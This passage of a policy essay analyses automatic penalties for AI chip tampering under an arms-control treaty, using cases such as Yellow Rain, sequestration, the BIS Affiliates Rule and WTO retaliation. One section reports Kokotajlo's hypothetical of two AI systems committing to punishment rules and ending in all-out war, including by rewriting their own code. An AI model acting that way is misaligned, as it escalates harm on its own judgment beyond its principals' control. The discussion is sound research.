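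Halting chip shipments to the host state makes sense if the state tampered with the chips, or perhaps if it knowingly let the operator do so. If smugglers robbed the site, the penalty might fall on their victim. One argument for holding governments responsible regardless of fault is that it would still give them a reason to guard their data centres, but few governments would accept that much responsibility for crimes they had tried to prevent.

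Breaches also differ in importance. Roberts recalls that during the Cold War it became important to distinguish militarily significant Soviet cheating from violations that only cast doubt on Moscow's honesty. A trigger based on the number of alarms does not account for this difference. Thieves who steal 400 chips to resell them may do the agreement less harm than a national laboratory that opens four and learns how to defeat the sensors.

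### Staged alarms

Automatic penalties give outsiders a reason to cause false alarms. *Anti-Tamper Radio* mentions that jamming the radio sensor also sets off the tamper response, and concludes that the attacker gains nothing. That is true of a thief who wants the keys inside the device, but jamming would work for an attacker who wants the owner punished.

Defences against hidden tampering may not prevent deliberate false alarms. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues consider an attacker who feeds false signals to the sensor to conceal a needle, and they make the radio pattern inside the case unpredictable so that the attacker cannot imitate it. But someone who wants to cause an alarm doesn't need to imitate the pattern, because any disturbance will set it off. Keeping the sensors out of reach of remote commands, as the guarantee-processor design does, would not stop a bribed technician from triggering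 them by hand.

Staging alarms to frame a country could be very easy. If eight opened enclosures trigger the penalty, a technician could cut a country off from new AI chips for six months by opening eight. The accuser might want this, especially if it was looking for an excuse to stop supplying a rival. So might a third country that would benefit from a quarrel between the United States and China. If everybody knows that alarms can be staged, a guilty state can always claim that somebody framed it.

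If the parties measured the false-alarm rate in a trial period before any penalties applied, a state that planned to cheat later could stage a few dozen alarms at its own sites so that the parties would raise the threshold for penalties.

### Yellow Rain

Accusers acting in good faith can also damage a coalition, as the Reagan administration may have done with its "Yellow Rain" charges. On 13 September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in Southeast Asia. The administration said the Soviet Union was supplying its allies in Laos and Cambodia with trichothecenes, which are poisons made by fungi. Its evidence was mainly refugees' accounts, leaves and stones with yellow spots that refugees had handed in, and laboratory tests that found the poisons in some samples.

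Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, reviewed the declassified record and found each kind of evidence inadequate. In January 1982 a British government scientist looked at a sample under a microscope and saw mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviets had added the pollen to carry the poison into people's lungs. But it came from local plants, and the mixture differed from one spot to the next, even on the same leaf. In 1984 Matthew Meselson and two bee specialists watched wild honeybees in Thailand drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots of faeces, which looked identical to the supposed poison, over an acre or more in a few minutes.

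Nearly all the toxin tests behind the charge came from a single laboratory at the University of Minnesota, which had handled large amounts of the same toxins, trichothecenes, for years and so risked contaminating its samples. A US Army laboratory found no trichothecenes in 251 environmental samples, and British, French and Swedish defence laboratories found none either. The Minnesota laboratory had reported positive results for nearly 40 per cent of about 80 blood and urine samples from supposed victims. But an internal American report of 1987 listed positive results for 24 of 146 people who were supposedly unexposed, about one in six, and concluded that such samples could not serve as evidence of an attack.

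The interviews were also unreliable. Interpreters had picked out refugees who claimed to have seen attacks, and the interviewers asked leading questions. From late 1983, a more careful American team checked the accounts. One man who had described attacks and six deaths seen "with his own eyes" admitted that he had only heard about the attacks from others.

America's allies disagreed about the charge. Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, lists 14 countries that ran their own investigations. Canada, Britain and France publicly supported the charge and Australia openly doubted it, but most stayed silent, partly because they feared harming arms control talks with Moscow. Public statements did not reliably reflect the evidence. A British minister endorsed the American position in December 1982, eleven months after the British scientist had identified the pollen. Laos and Vietnam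 refused to let UN experts visit the sites, and the experts could neither confirm the charge nor dismiss it.

Tucker considered the matter unresolved. Reports of attacks had matched intelligence about military operations surprisingly well, and an American naval researcher had found that trichothecenes can disappear from a leaf in less than a week, which might explain the later negative tests. Meselson and Robinson reply that the pure toxins are stable, and that no experiment appears to show them breaking down under the conditions in which the samples were stored. Meselson was a leading party to the dispute, so his account is not neutral. But his side has much the stronger case, partly because several governments' own laboratories made the pollen findings and nobody ever recovered a contaminated munition.

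If an automatic penalty had applied, the allies would have had to punish Moscow on evidence many of them doubted, or break the rule. The governments of countries that supply AI chips and chipmaking machines could face the same choice after one disputed batch of alarms. A government that had halted exports after a false alarm from a bad solder joint would probably demand more proof the next time, even if that violation was real.

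### Waiting for inspectors to decide

One safeguard against false alarms is to delay the penalty until inspectors have concluded that tampering occurred. They could compare the suspect chips with others from the same batch, send parts to independent laboratories along with untouched controls, and question the technicians separately. The American team that re-examined the refugees' stories did careful work of this kind, but it took two years to report that the information was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions, and the US government never publicly acknowledged the result. If a chip inspection took as long, a violator could use the chips for two years without penalty.

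People sometimes rush decisions that need care, and taking more time does not always make them careful. The American strike on a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant in August 1998 rested on a single soil sample, collected nearby, that tested positive for an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. Tucker notes that no laboratory in a neutral country had confirmed the result and that nobody had analysed control samples.

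There is also disagreement about how much proof to require. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, argued to Tucker that "the world is not a courtroom" and that rigid standards would leave future violations unpunished. Meselson and his colleagues answered that officials had skipped normal forensic checks and treated a hypothesis as a conclusion. Tucker would let the standard of proof depend on the consequence. A balance of evidence would justify more intrusive inspections, but sanctions would require something close to proof in a criminal trial. For chips, a set number of alarms would automatically trigger an inspection, but the penalty would be imposed only after the inspectors made their finding, unless the parties preferred graduated penalties.

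The delay lets frightened officials stall, or do what Clinton called fudging the facts, and this partly harms the innocent. Suppose a review clears nine in ten of the innocent states that a trigger would have punished, but political pressure also lets half of the real violators off. With 90 per cent detection, by the arithmetic applied earlier to Iklé's problem, the punishment must be eleven times as heavy to deter as well as before. Innocent states would suffer a tenth as many penalties, but each would be eleven times worse, so the review would leave them no better off.

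If inspectors cleared 99 in 100 of the innocent states, the harm to innocent states would fall by almost nine tenths, even if half the violators escaped punishment. If inspectors cleared only nine in ten but resisted the pressure, so that every detected violator was still punished, the harm would fall by nine tenths and the punishment could stay light.

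## How an automatic penalty can lock in escalation

Careful inspectors can prevent an automatic penalty against an innocent state, but a penalty against a guilty state can still lock in escalation. If the target retaliates, both governments may soon want to stop while the rule forces one or both to continue. In Fearon's model, leaders who tie their hands run a higher risk of war than leaders who sink costs, which hints at this danger.

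### A penalty that nobody wants to carry out

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, described the extreme case in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, which Air Force Magazine excerpted in *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined that the United States could spend $10 billion to build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Hundreds of sensors across the country would feed a computer, which would set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. If the program had no errors, the device seemed an ideal deterrent to a direct attack, because no American would decide whether to respond and so none could be frightened out of responding.

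Kahn rejected the doomsday machine, although people have often taken him for its advocate. He accepted that it gives deterrence the best possible chance of working, but objected that a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". He thought most leaders would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or give in to the other side, than buy one.

According to a Hudson Institute paper, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine does well on the first four but is not controllable. A milder automatic penalty has the same problem, because whatever makes it inexorable also makes it harder to control.

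Suppose, to use invented figures, that an automatic rule cuts the yearly chance of a violation from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. The rule still does more harm than good if a violation under it, including the penalty and any reprisal, is more than ten times as harmful as an unpunished one. The doomsday machine would do so much harm if triggered that almost no reduction in the chance of an attack could justify it.

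The American budget cuts of March 2013 are an example of a penalty that its designers hoped never to use. AIP's *OMB Releases Report on Automatic Budget Cuts* (2012) describes how the House of Representatives passed the Budget Control Act on 1 August 2011, less than a day before the government would have defaulted. A committee of twelve members of Congress, split equally between the parties, had until 23 November to agree on a plan to cut deficits by at least $1.5 trillion over ten years. If Congress did not then enact at least $1.2 trillion of deficit reduction, the Act would automatically cut both defence and domestic programmes.

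The White House budget office later explained that the threat was meant to push both parties to compromise, and that the cuts were "never intended to be implemented" (reproduced in ForexLive's *White House*). The committee deadlocked anyway. Congress postponed the cuts from January to March 2013, and on 1 March President Obama ordered reductions of $85.3 billion. Apart from an exception for military personnel, his administration could not choose which programmes to spare or how deeply to cut them. GAO's *2013 Sequestration* (2014), a report by Congress's auditors, found that seven agencies sent more than 770,000 employees home without pay for one to seven days. Officials had also put off decisions about resources because they did not know whether the cuts would happen.

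The threat failed even though both parties disliked the result. Each could hope that the other would give way first, and after the deadline they could stop the cuts only by agreeing, which they had just failed to do. Two governments in a dispute over chip tampering would have the same problem if both had to consent before a penalty could end.

On the other hand, the damage was limited and Congress gradually undid some of it. Spending laws passed later in March reduced the total to $80.5 billion, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* lists five laws between 2012 and 2019 that changed the spending limits or how they were enforced. This suggests that an automatic penalty is tolerable if the people who set it choose one they could bear to carry out. But Congress had imposed this penalty on its own government, so it did not have to worry that a foreign power would retaliate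 before lawmakers could change their minds.

### An attack on the rule itself

A target may try to get rid of the rule instead of contesting a single penalty. The US Affiliates Rule of September 2025 came under this kind of pressure, although it did not punish any particular violation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, was concerned that firms on its restricted lists could evade the restrictions by trading through unlisted affiliates. The new rule automatically extended those restrictions to any foreign firm at least 50 per cent owned by listed firms. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains that stakes are added together, so a firm is covered if one listed company owns 30 per cent of it and another owns 20 per cent. No official had to name the affiliate or show that it had done anything wrong.

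In October 2025 China announced new controls on rare earth exports. On 30 October the United States and China reached a truce in Busan, South Korea. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending its rare earth restrictions. The American suspension was to last a year. When it began on 10 November, the rule had been in force for about six weeks.

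The rule would have returned on 10 November 2026 if BIS had done nothing. In September, the two governments extended their truce by two months, and on the last day of the suspension BIS published an extension of it. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS has neither withdrawn the rule nor changed its substance. The restrictions will return after 10 January 2027 unless BIS acts again. BIS has given no substantive reason for the extension, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes, but the dates match the truce exactly.

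This sequence is what one would expect if retaliation can get an automatic rule lifted. But the two countries had been in a trade dispute for most of the year, and China might have restricted rare earths even without the Affiliates Rule. The truce also covered tariffs, port fees and Chinese purchases of American soybeans, so it is hard to tell which concession was made in exchange for which.

The case does show that an automatic rule can be easier to trade away than the decisions it replaces. Because the rule covered every majority-owned affiliate without a separate decision about each, a single agency could release them all at once. If BIS had spent years listing the affiliates one by one, American negotiators would have had to reverse many separate decisions, each with its own file of evidence. A Chinese official who remembers 2025 may now think it quite likely that Washington would suspend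 an automatic chip penalty too. In the worked example of tampering and retaliation, a violator who puts that chance above one in six has reason to retaliate.

The power to suspend the rule kept escalation from being locked in, because it gave both governments a way to retreat. If the law had forbidden suspension, the rare earth controls might have stayed in place too, and both sides could have added more restrictions.

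### Automatic replies on both sides

The danger grows if the target has an automatic rule of its own. Suppose one state imposes a penalty worth 10, and each side then answers the other's latest measure with one that is k times as large. After n steps, the total harm is

10 × (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k).

If k is below 1, the replies shrink and the total approaches a limit of 10/(1 − k). If k is 1 or more, there is no limit. (When k is exactly 1, the formula does not apply, and every step simply adds another 10.)

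| Each reply as a multiple of the last (k) | Size of the tenth step | Total after 10 steps | Total after 20 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 45 | 49 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 65 | 88 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 200 | none |
| 1.1 | 24 | 159 | 573 | none |
| 1.2 | 52 | 260 | 1,867 | none |

k can exceed 1 even if neither government wants to escalate. Suppose each programs its rule to answer with 90 per cent of the harm it has suffered, so that any exchange should die out. But each counts only three quarters of the harm its own measures do. A reply that it believes does 0.9 times the harm it suffered therefore does 0.9/0.75 = 1.2 times that harm. Both governments think they are de-escalating, but after ten steps they have done 260 units of harm between them.

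Mistakes of this size are easy to make with chips and minerals. A supplier that halts chip shipments might measure the harm by its own lost sales, while the buyer measures it by a year's delay in its AI research. If the buyer then bans mineral exports, it might measure the harm by the modest price of the minerals, while the supplier measures it by the factories that cannot run without them.

One government may not be able to stop the escalation by restraint alone. If one side replies with 1.4 times the harm it suffered and the other with 0.8 times, each pair of replies multiplies the harm by 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12, so the penalties keep growing. The restrained side would have to reply with less than about 0.71 times the harm it suffered to make them shrink.

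Real governments would not keep to a fixed multiple for long. Pool (1961), in *On Escalation and Deterrence*, argued that wars tend to escalate only until one more step would leave the losing side even worse off. Schelling (1980) was less sure where such an exchange would end. He wrote that if a country answers a limited nuclear strike in kind, the process "may taper off, or it may explode". The trouble with an automatic reply is that nobody asks before each step whether it would leave their side worse off. If officials needed a month to approve each measure, they would have nine chances to stop before the tenth. If software issued a new export ban every day, they would have little more than a week to stop it before the tenth.

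Limiting the number of automatic steps would help at any value of k. Three steps at k = 1.2 add up to about 36, and any further step would need a decision. But a government can limit only its own steps unless the other side agrees to the same limit.

### The race to commit first

Kahn saw that such a rule would also tempt the other side to write one. He imagined a second device, the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", which would blow up the world if the Soviet Union broke any article of a criminal code the Americans wrote for it. The Soviets would rush to build their own machine, and each side would try to publish its code first. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from having a doomsday machine.

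Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on risks from advanced AI, later named the problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that choose only by the consequences they expect and care nothing about how a situation arose. Such an agent will threaten anybody who seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat, so it gains a great deal by committing before the other agent does. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

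In this argument, a side commits "first" if the other side learns of its commitment before making its own. A secret commitment gives no advantage, because the opponent cannot take it into account. The disaster happens when both sides commit before either learns of the other's commitment.

In his example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying heavily. Both count demanding more than a fair share as bullying, but they use slightly different theoretical standards of fair division. When they meet years later, each considers the other a bully, and they end up in all-out war. States could end up in a similar position if one had promised to halt shipments after any tampering with a chip, and the other had promised to ban mineral exports after any halt based on disputed evidence.

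Kokotajlo responds to the objection that clever agents would foresee the bad outcome and commit to something better. He replies that each has a motive to commit early, so it may do so before it has thought the matter through. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that AI systems could bind themselves more easily than people can, by changing their own code, and might care less about their reputations. He also says he is not certain the problem is a big one.

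*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; "ASI" is artificial superintelligence) proposed a solution to these races, but its author added a few days later that the argument had a potentially fatal flaw and that the races might remain a serious problem. A simpler remedy would be a compulsory delay before any commitment became binding, during which each side could see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. But this might only start another race, to make the best use of the delay.

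For states, the objection from human experience has more force. Legislatures debate laws in public, often for months, so two governments would be unlikely to bind themselves without knowing what the other was doing. They also deal with each other year after year, which makes a reputation for bullying damaging. An agreement on AI chips could set both sides' penalties in one text, so that neither could gain by moving first. However, a government that expected such negotiations might rush to pass its own automatic penalty first, so that it could present the law as fixed.

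Fear can also make governments act early. Pool observed that if both sides see that one of them is about to escalate, the other may escalate first. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether each side's fear of what the other fears could multiply a small initial chance of attack. An automatic penalty with a fixed starting date could lead its target to escalate early. If a complaint leads to a halt in chip shipments after 30 days, the target has 30 days to cut off minerals while it can still buy chips.

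### Losing the inspectors

A state that suffers a penalty may respond by ending the cooperation that made detection possible. Inspectors see broken seals only because the host government lets them into the building, and throwing them out might be the cheapest reprisal it has. (Iran offers no clean test, because it had suspended cooperation with inspectors before the UN sanctions returned.)

Iklé's problem becomes much harder when tampering is less likely to be detected. Suppose the chance of detection falls from 90 per cent to 30 per cent, and punishment always follows detection. At 90 per cent, a penalty worth a ninth of the gain from cheating was enough to deter it. At 30 per cent, the penalty has to be worth more than twice the gain, or about 21 times the earlier penalty.

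A very heavy penalty may also remove the deterrent against further tampering. In the hypothetical data centre with 400 broken seals, suppose the rule stopped all new chips, spare parts and licence renewals at once. If the host state knew how to free its chips from the licence system, it would have nothing more to lose by opening the other 19,600. Pool held that the forces each side still has in reserve may decide a war more than the battles already under way. Penalties held in reserve could likewise matter more than those already imposed. He also warned that people with no admissible way to defend their interests may resort to inadmissible ones. A state that cannot appeal against a chip penalty, or work its way back to normal supplies, may see no point in obeying the rest of the agreement.

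A discretionary penalty could also lead a host to expel the inspectors, but a government with discretion can hold back when it values their access more than the punishment. In the earlier worked example, a punisher that faces no reprisal gains 3 by punishing. If punishing also meant losing inspections worth 4, it would do better to leave the violation unpunished, but an automatic rule would impose the penalty anyway.

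If operating licences lapsed when an inspection was overdue, a state that expelled inspectors would lose the use of its licensed chips. But the lapse would not stop chips that the state's engineers had already unlocked, and those are the ones the inspectors would most want to find.

### Leaving something to chance

Schelling described a middle course between certain and discretionary punishment, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". He thought a state generally has to threaten that it will act. If it says only that it may act, it admits that it can still choose, and its opponent can guess that it will prefer not to act. But a threat that it may act is credible if the state does not fully control what happens.

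Schelling gave the example of a hitchhiker who pulls a gun on a driver. The driver would not crash the car on purpose, and the hitchhiker knows it. But the driver can press the accelerator to the floor, putting both of them at some risk of a fatal accident until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. Schelling thought that limited wars between nuclear powers work similarly. Even if both governments do all they can to keep the fighting small, neither can be sure that it will stay small, so every step adds to a risk they share. He pictured a series of trip wires, each more likely than the last to set off a general war.

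Threatening a risk of war has an advantage over threatening certain war when deterrence fails. If a state has threatened all-out war and the opponent goes ahead, it must either start the war or lose its credibility. If it has instead created a one-in-twenty chance of war, the odds are nineteen to one that it will avoid war. The threat also remains credible afterwards, because surviving the risk once gives little reason to think it is safe, as in Russian roulette.

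The parties to a chip agreement could copy this literally by holding a public lottery after each detected violation. In the worked example, tampering is worth 10, inspectors detect it 80 per cent of the time, and the violator loses 30 if an irrevocable penalty is applied. If the penalty follows detection with probability p, tampering has an expected value of 10 − 24p, which is negative once p exceeds about 0.42. A coin toss would therefore be enough to deter tampering, and half the violators caught would face neither a penalty nor a confrontation.

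But a guaranteed penalty of 15 would deter just as well and be easier to defend in public than a coin toss. Schelling needed chance because nuclear war cannot be divided into smaller penalties, whereas governments can easily cut a six-month halt in shipments to three months. A lottery would make more sense for a penalty that cannot be divided, such as ending the whole agreement.

Chance would more naturally come in after the penalty. A three-month halt is bearable in itself, but between the United States and China it carries some risk of a wider trade war that neither government could be sure of containing. This shared risk would help deter a violator, and nobody has to write it into the treaty. The violator can reduce it by giving way. But the punisher faces the same risk, and a government that already fears escalation may find even a small risk too great. Schelling admitted that this is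 unavoidable, because reducing the risk to oneself also reduces it for the opponent.

A risky threat may also go off when nobody has done anything wrong, much as a watchdog that bites trespassers may bite other people too. Schelling worked out a condition for this. Let p again be the chance that the penalty falls on a state caught cheating, and let ap be the chance that it falls on one that complies. If compliance is worth 1 to the state that makes the threat, and it loses Y when the penalty goes off, the threat is worth making only if

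(1 − ap) − apY > 0, which means p < 1 / (a(1 + Y)).

With Y at 19 and a at 0.1 (both invented), the penalty is worth the risk only if p is below 0.5. Deterrence in the worked example needs p above 0.42, so only values between 0.42 and 0.5 would work. If the watchdog were twice as indiscriminate, with a at 0.2, p would have to be below 0.25, and no value would both deter cheating and be worth the risk. This is another reason to want reliable sensors before attaching a large penalty to them.

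### Escalation without an automatic rule

Governments that keep full discretion also escalate, often because they misjudge what the other side will do. Pool's examples include Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, which hurt Britain but brought the United States into the war, and the pursuit of North Korean forces towards the Chinese border, which brought China into the Korean War. No automatic rule forced either decision. A published rule might have prevented some of the misjudgement, because the attackers would have known what response to expect.

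Schelling doubted that discretion gives governments as much control as they suppose. Several people share in a decision during a crisis, and they disagree about values and the enemy's intentions. The result may depend on who is in the room, which studies are ready and how forceful a particular adviser is. He concluded that no government has a firm plan even for all the important contingencies it can foresee. A state that tampers with chips under a discretionary rule is therefore guessing at a response that the other government could not predict either.

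Discretion can also delay a response until it is too large. Suppose a government overlooks nine small violations that each call for a penalty of 3, then loses patience at the tenth and punishes them all at once with a penalty of 30. If the violator retaliates with 1.2 times the harm it suffered, it inflicts 36. Had the government punished the first violation, the retaliation would have been 3.6, and the violator might have stopped there. The late penalty may also surprise a violator that went unpunished nine times, and it may take the penalty for a new act of hostility. Frightened governments are especially likely to behave like this, because they put off every confrontation until they can no longer avoid one.

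Pool's ladder metaphor supports small automatic penalties for the same reason. He imagined each great power's weapons as the rungs of a ladder, and argued that missing rungs in the middle can speed up escalation. A side with no moderate response must either accept a loss or escalate to something much worse. A modest penalty that takes effect without debate would supply one of the lower rungs, as long as governments still decided for themselves whether to escalate further.

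An automatic rule makes a government's response easier to predict before a violation, but removes the chance to correct a mistake afterwards. Predictability is probably worth more when the penalty is a short halt in chip shipments, because both sides could tolerate a mistake. A complete and open-ended cut-off could start a trade war between two great powers, so the chance to stop seems worth keeping, even though a frightened government may use it to do nothing.

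## How a treaty rule for chip tampering could be written

A treaty could make a short halt in chip shipments automatic and leave any larger penalty for governments to decide. None of the main published drafts does this. They describe in detail how to detect violations, but mostly leave the response to a council or to each state.

### What the drafts make compulsory

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Its article on disputes gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The complainant can then go to the Executive Council. If the Council finds a violation, it chooses from a list of responses, none of which is compulsory.

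At first the Council's only members are the United States and China, and it acts by consensus, so either country could block a finding that it was in violation. Either could also block a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site of its own, because the Council has to approve these inspections. Once the Council approves one, the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours.

A separate article lets a member act alone if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. It may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres, but should normally try sanctions first. The other members promise not to retaliate against such actions if they are measured. But each state decides for itself whether to act, and 400 broken seals would be weak grounds for an air strike.

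The draft does specify some consequences. A state that discovers a training run above the limit must report it and stop it. Factories that inspectors cannot track must stop making AI chips. If the treaty's technical body cannot verify what certain chips are doing, their owner must switch them off and let inspectors check that they stay off. A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment.

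The duty to switch off unverifiable chips comes closest to an automatic penalty for tampering, since a chip with a broken seal is hard to verify. But switching the chips off only ends the forbidden use, so Iklé would have called it a restorative measure. The technical body must also first conclude that it cannot verify the chips, and either power can veto its decisions.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book about superintelligence, shares much of this text but has a larger council. The council has the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and it decides by majority without vetoes, so a great power could lose the vote on its own case. An earlier draft, in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have states report suspected violations to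 the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

| Draft | Who finds a violation | Penalty for a violation | Notice needed to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | The United States and China, by consensus | Optional: more monitoring, surrender of hardware, a call for sanctions, or a recommendation of Protective Actions | 12 months |
| If Anyone Builds It | A 15-member council, by majority | The same four options | 12 months |
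| Miotti | Nobody named; states settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means | None | 6 months |

Other proposals leave the question open. Baker and colleagues list ways the parties could respond to a serious violation, ranging from no longer complying themselves to withdrawing shared AI benefits or launching cyberattacks. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes pessimistically that the great powers could not halt each other's AI development and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

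### Retaliation with a ceiling

Governments have already tried to make trade retaliation lawful and limited. If a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) loses a case and does not comply within a reasonable time, the winner may suspend trade concessions, usually by raising tariffs. The retaliation must be equivalent to the harm the breach causes, and arbitrators set the amount if the two sides disagree. In 1999, arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of European trade a year over the EU's ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle.

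With a ceiling, the target knows how much harm to expect, and it is harder to present the measure as the start of a trade war. But the equivalence standard also limits retaliation to continuing harm, so a government that breaks a rule for three years, loses the case and then complies usually faces no penalty. This may be tolerable for tariffs, which governments publish, but it would do little to deter chip tampering, which owners will try to hide.

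The WTO also made rulings hard to block. Before 1995, a government that lost a case could prevent the other members from adopting the ruling. Under the new rules, members adopted a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agreed to reject it.

The United States found a way around this. The losing side in a WTO dispute can appeal, and a ruling cannot take effect until the appeal ends. The United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges for years, and in December 2019 the appeals body was left with too few members to hear a case. In September 2020 a WTO panel ruled for China in a dispute over American tariffs. The United States appealed the next month, and the ruling was left without effect because the appeals body could not hear the case. A chip agreement could guard against this by letting inspectors and arbitrators stay in office until their successors take over.

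### The Phase One deal

The United States and China barred counter-retaliation in their "Phase One" trade deal of January 2020. Under its enforcement chapter, a complaint went from designated officials to their deputy ministers and then to the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier. If they could not settle it, the complainant could suspend one of its own obligations or take another proportionate measure. The accused government could not retaliate if it believed the complainant had acted in good faith. Otherwise, its remedy was to leave the whole agreement, on 60 days' notice.

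Such a clause makes retaliation more expensive for a state that values the agreement. In the earlier worked example, the penalty cost the violator 30, a reprisal cost it another 5, and retaliation paid once q, the chance that it would get the penalty lifted, exceeded 1/6. If the violator must also give up an agreement worth V in order to retaliate, it pays only when

30q > 5 + V.

With V at 10, retaliation pays only if q exceeds one half. With V at 25 or more, it never pays, even if it is certain to work. But the clause does nothing against a government that disguises its retaliation, for example by claiming to have found environmental problems at the mines that supply its rival.

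China soon gave Washington a reason to use the chapter. It had promised that its purchases of American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 would exceed the 2017 level by at least $200 billion in total. Chad Bown, a trade economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, calculated that it bought less than 60 per cent of its total commitment and none of the extra $200 billion. American officials complained, but the United States appears never to have taken a measure under the chapter. In October 2025, six days before the truce in Busan, it instead used its own trade law to open an investigation into China's compliance.

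The reasons for this restraint are not clear. The pandemic gave China a partial excuse, and the agreement provided for consultations after unforeseeable events. The United States had also kept its tariffs on most Chinese imports, so its preferred penalty was already in use. The ban on counter-retaliation has never really been tested, because the agreement allowed the complainant to act but did not require it to.

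### Who opens the case and who decides it

A chip treaty could put that duty on the inspectorate, which would have to open a case whenever alarms at a site reached a set number. No member would then have to risk retaliation by opening a case itself. The duty would need its own default, since a frightened director could delay. The monitoring system could publish the count to all members, and the case would open after five days whatever the director did. This would barely weaken deterrence, but governments could no longer overlook a trivial breach at a bad moment, and someone could force a case open by staging alarms.

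Neutral inspectors reduce the danger of punishing an innocent state and the temptation to fudge a finding. The MIRI draft requires both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection to approve the inspectors, which lets a guilty state reject one name after another. The parties could instead agree on a list of inspectors in advance, let each side strike a few names, and draw the team by lot from the rest.

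Careful inspectors will sometimes be unable to determine what happened, and a violator benefits from every unresolved case. The duty to switch off unverifiable chips limits that benefit. If inspectors can neither confirm tampering nor rule it out, the suspect chips stay off and there are no other consequences. A violator loses the use of those chips without being accused of anything, and an innocent state loses only a little computing power.

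A finding of tampering could be followed by a reverse vote, in which the penalty takes effect unless enough council members vote to stop it. Suppose a 15-member council excludes the accused, and stopping the penalty takes two thirds of the other 14, or ten members. If each member has an even chance of giving in to pressure, independently of the rest, there is about a 9 per cent chance that at least ten give in and stop the penalty. Under an ordinary rule, where ten members must vote to impose the penalty, the same pressure would block it 91 per cent of the time.

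In practice, governments follow their allies and trading partners, so a powerful state could probably win ten votes more often than this. A reverse vote weakens deterrence somewhat, but it lets members stop the penalty when almost all of them think the finding is wrong or the confrontation is too dangerous. On a council of two, as MIRI proposes, excluding the accused would leave its rival to decide alone. A reverse vote therefore needs a wider membership than the two great powers may be willing to accept.

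### What a violator would lose

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* compares two ways of enforcing limits on AI computing to two ways of collecting tax. An employer can withhold tax before paying the worker, or the authorities can pursue the money afterwards. Stopping a future chip delivery resembles withholding, because nobody has to enter the violator's territory, seize its property or make it pay a fine. This should reduce the risk of physical confrontation.

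The MIRI draft already contains most of the provisions that a suspension rule would need. Its technical body must approve every international chip transfer, and it presumes approval for transfers between members and denial for those involving outsiders. A suspension would temporarily remove the violator's presumption of approval, but this cannot deter a state that expects no chip deliveries.

Its size depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a country receives r chips a month, the suspension lasts T months, and suppliers deliver the whole backlog when it ends. Chips due on the first day arrive T months late and those due on the last day arrive on time, so the average delay is T/2 and the country loses

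rT²/2

chip-months of computing, where a chip-month is the use of one chip for a month. At 10,000 chips a month, a one-month suspension costs 5,000 chip-months, three months cost 45,000, and six months cost 180,000. A mistake that inspectors correct quickly therefore does little damage, while a long refusal becomes very expensive. The drawback is that halfway through a suspension, three quarters of the harm still lies ahead, so the target has reason to retaliate early on.

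This gives a rough way to fix the length. If tampering yields G chip-months of forbidden computing, which the violator keeps, and it has a chance c of being caught and penalised, the suspension deters once crT²/2 exceeds G. That means

T > √(2G/(cr)).

Suppose c is 40 per cent and a country receives 10,000 chips a month. If it uses 400 tampered chips for six months, it gains 2,400 chip-months of computing, and a suspension of about five weeks would be enough to deter it. If it uses all 20,000 chips at the site over the same period, it gains 120,000 chip-months, and the suspension would have to last nearly eight months. Both suspensions would need to be about three times as long if forbidden computing is worth ten times as much to the state as ordinary computing.

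A low ceiling on the penalty limits the damage from a false finding and gives the penalized state less reason to retaliate, but it encourages large violations. A ceiling that rises with the number of tampered chips would keep the penalty in proportion. The ceiling should also be a multiple of the gain from tampering, because the WTO's standard of equivalence would deter only a state that was sure to be caught. If the chance of being caught, c, is 0.4, the loss has to be at least two and a half times the gain.

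### How the penalty ends

A cure period, in which an accused state can put things right before the penalty starts, protects states that have made a mistake. But it can also let states cheat without penalty. Suppose a year's use of tampered chips is worth 10 to a state, and inspectors discover the tampering after three months. If the state can cure the violation by replacing the chips a month later, it keeps the benefit of four months' use, worth about 3.3. Switching off the suspect chips on the day of discovery would reduce this only to 2.5. The parties could therefore allow a state to cure a late explanation or a refusal of access, but not tampering that inspectors have confirmed.

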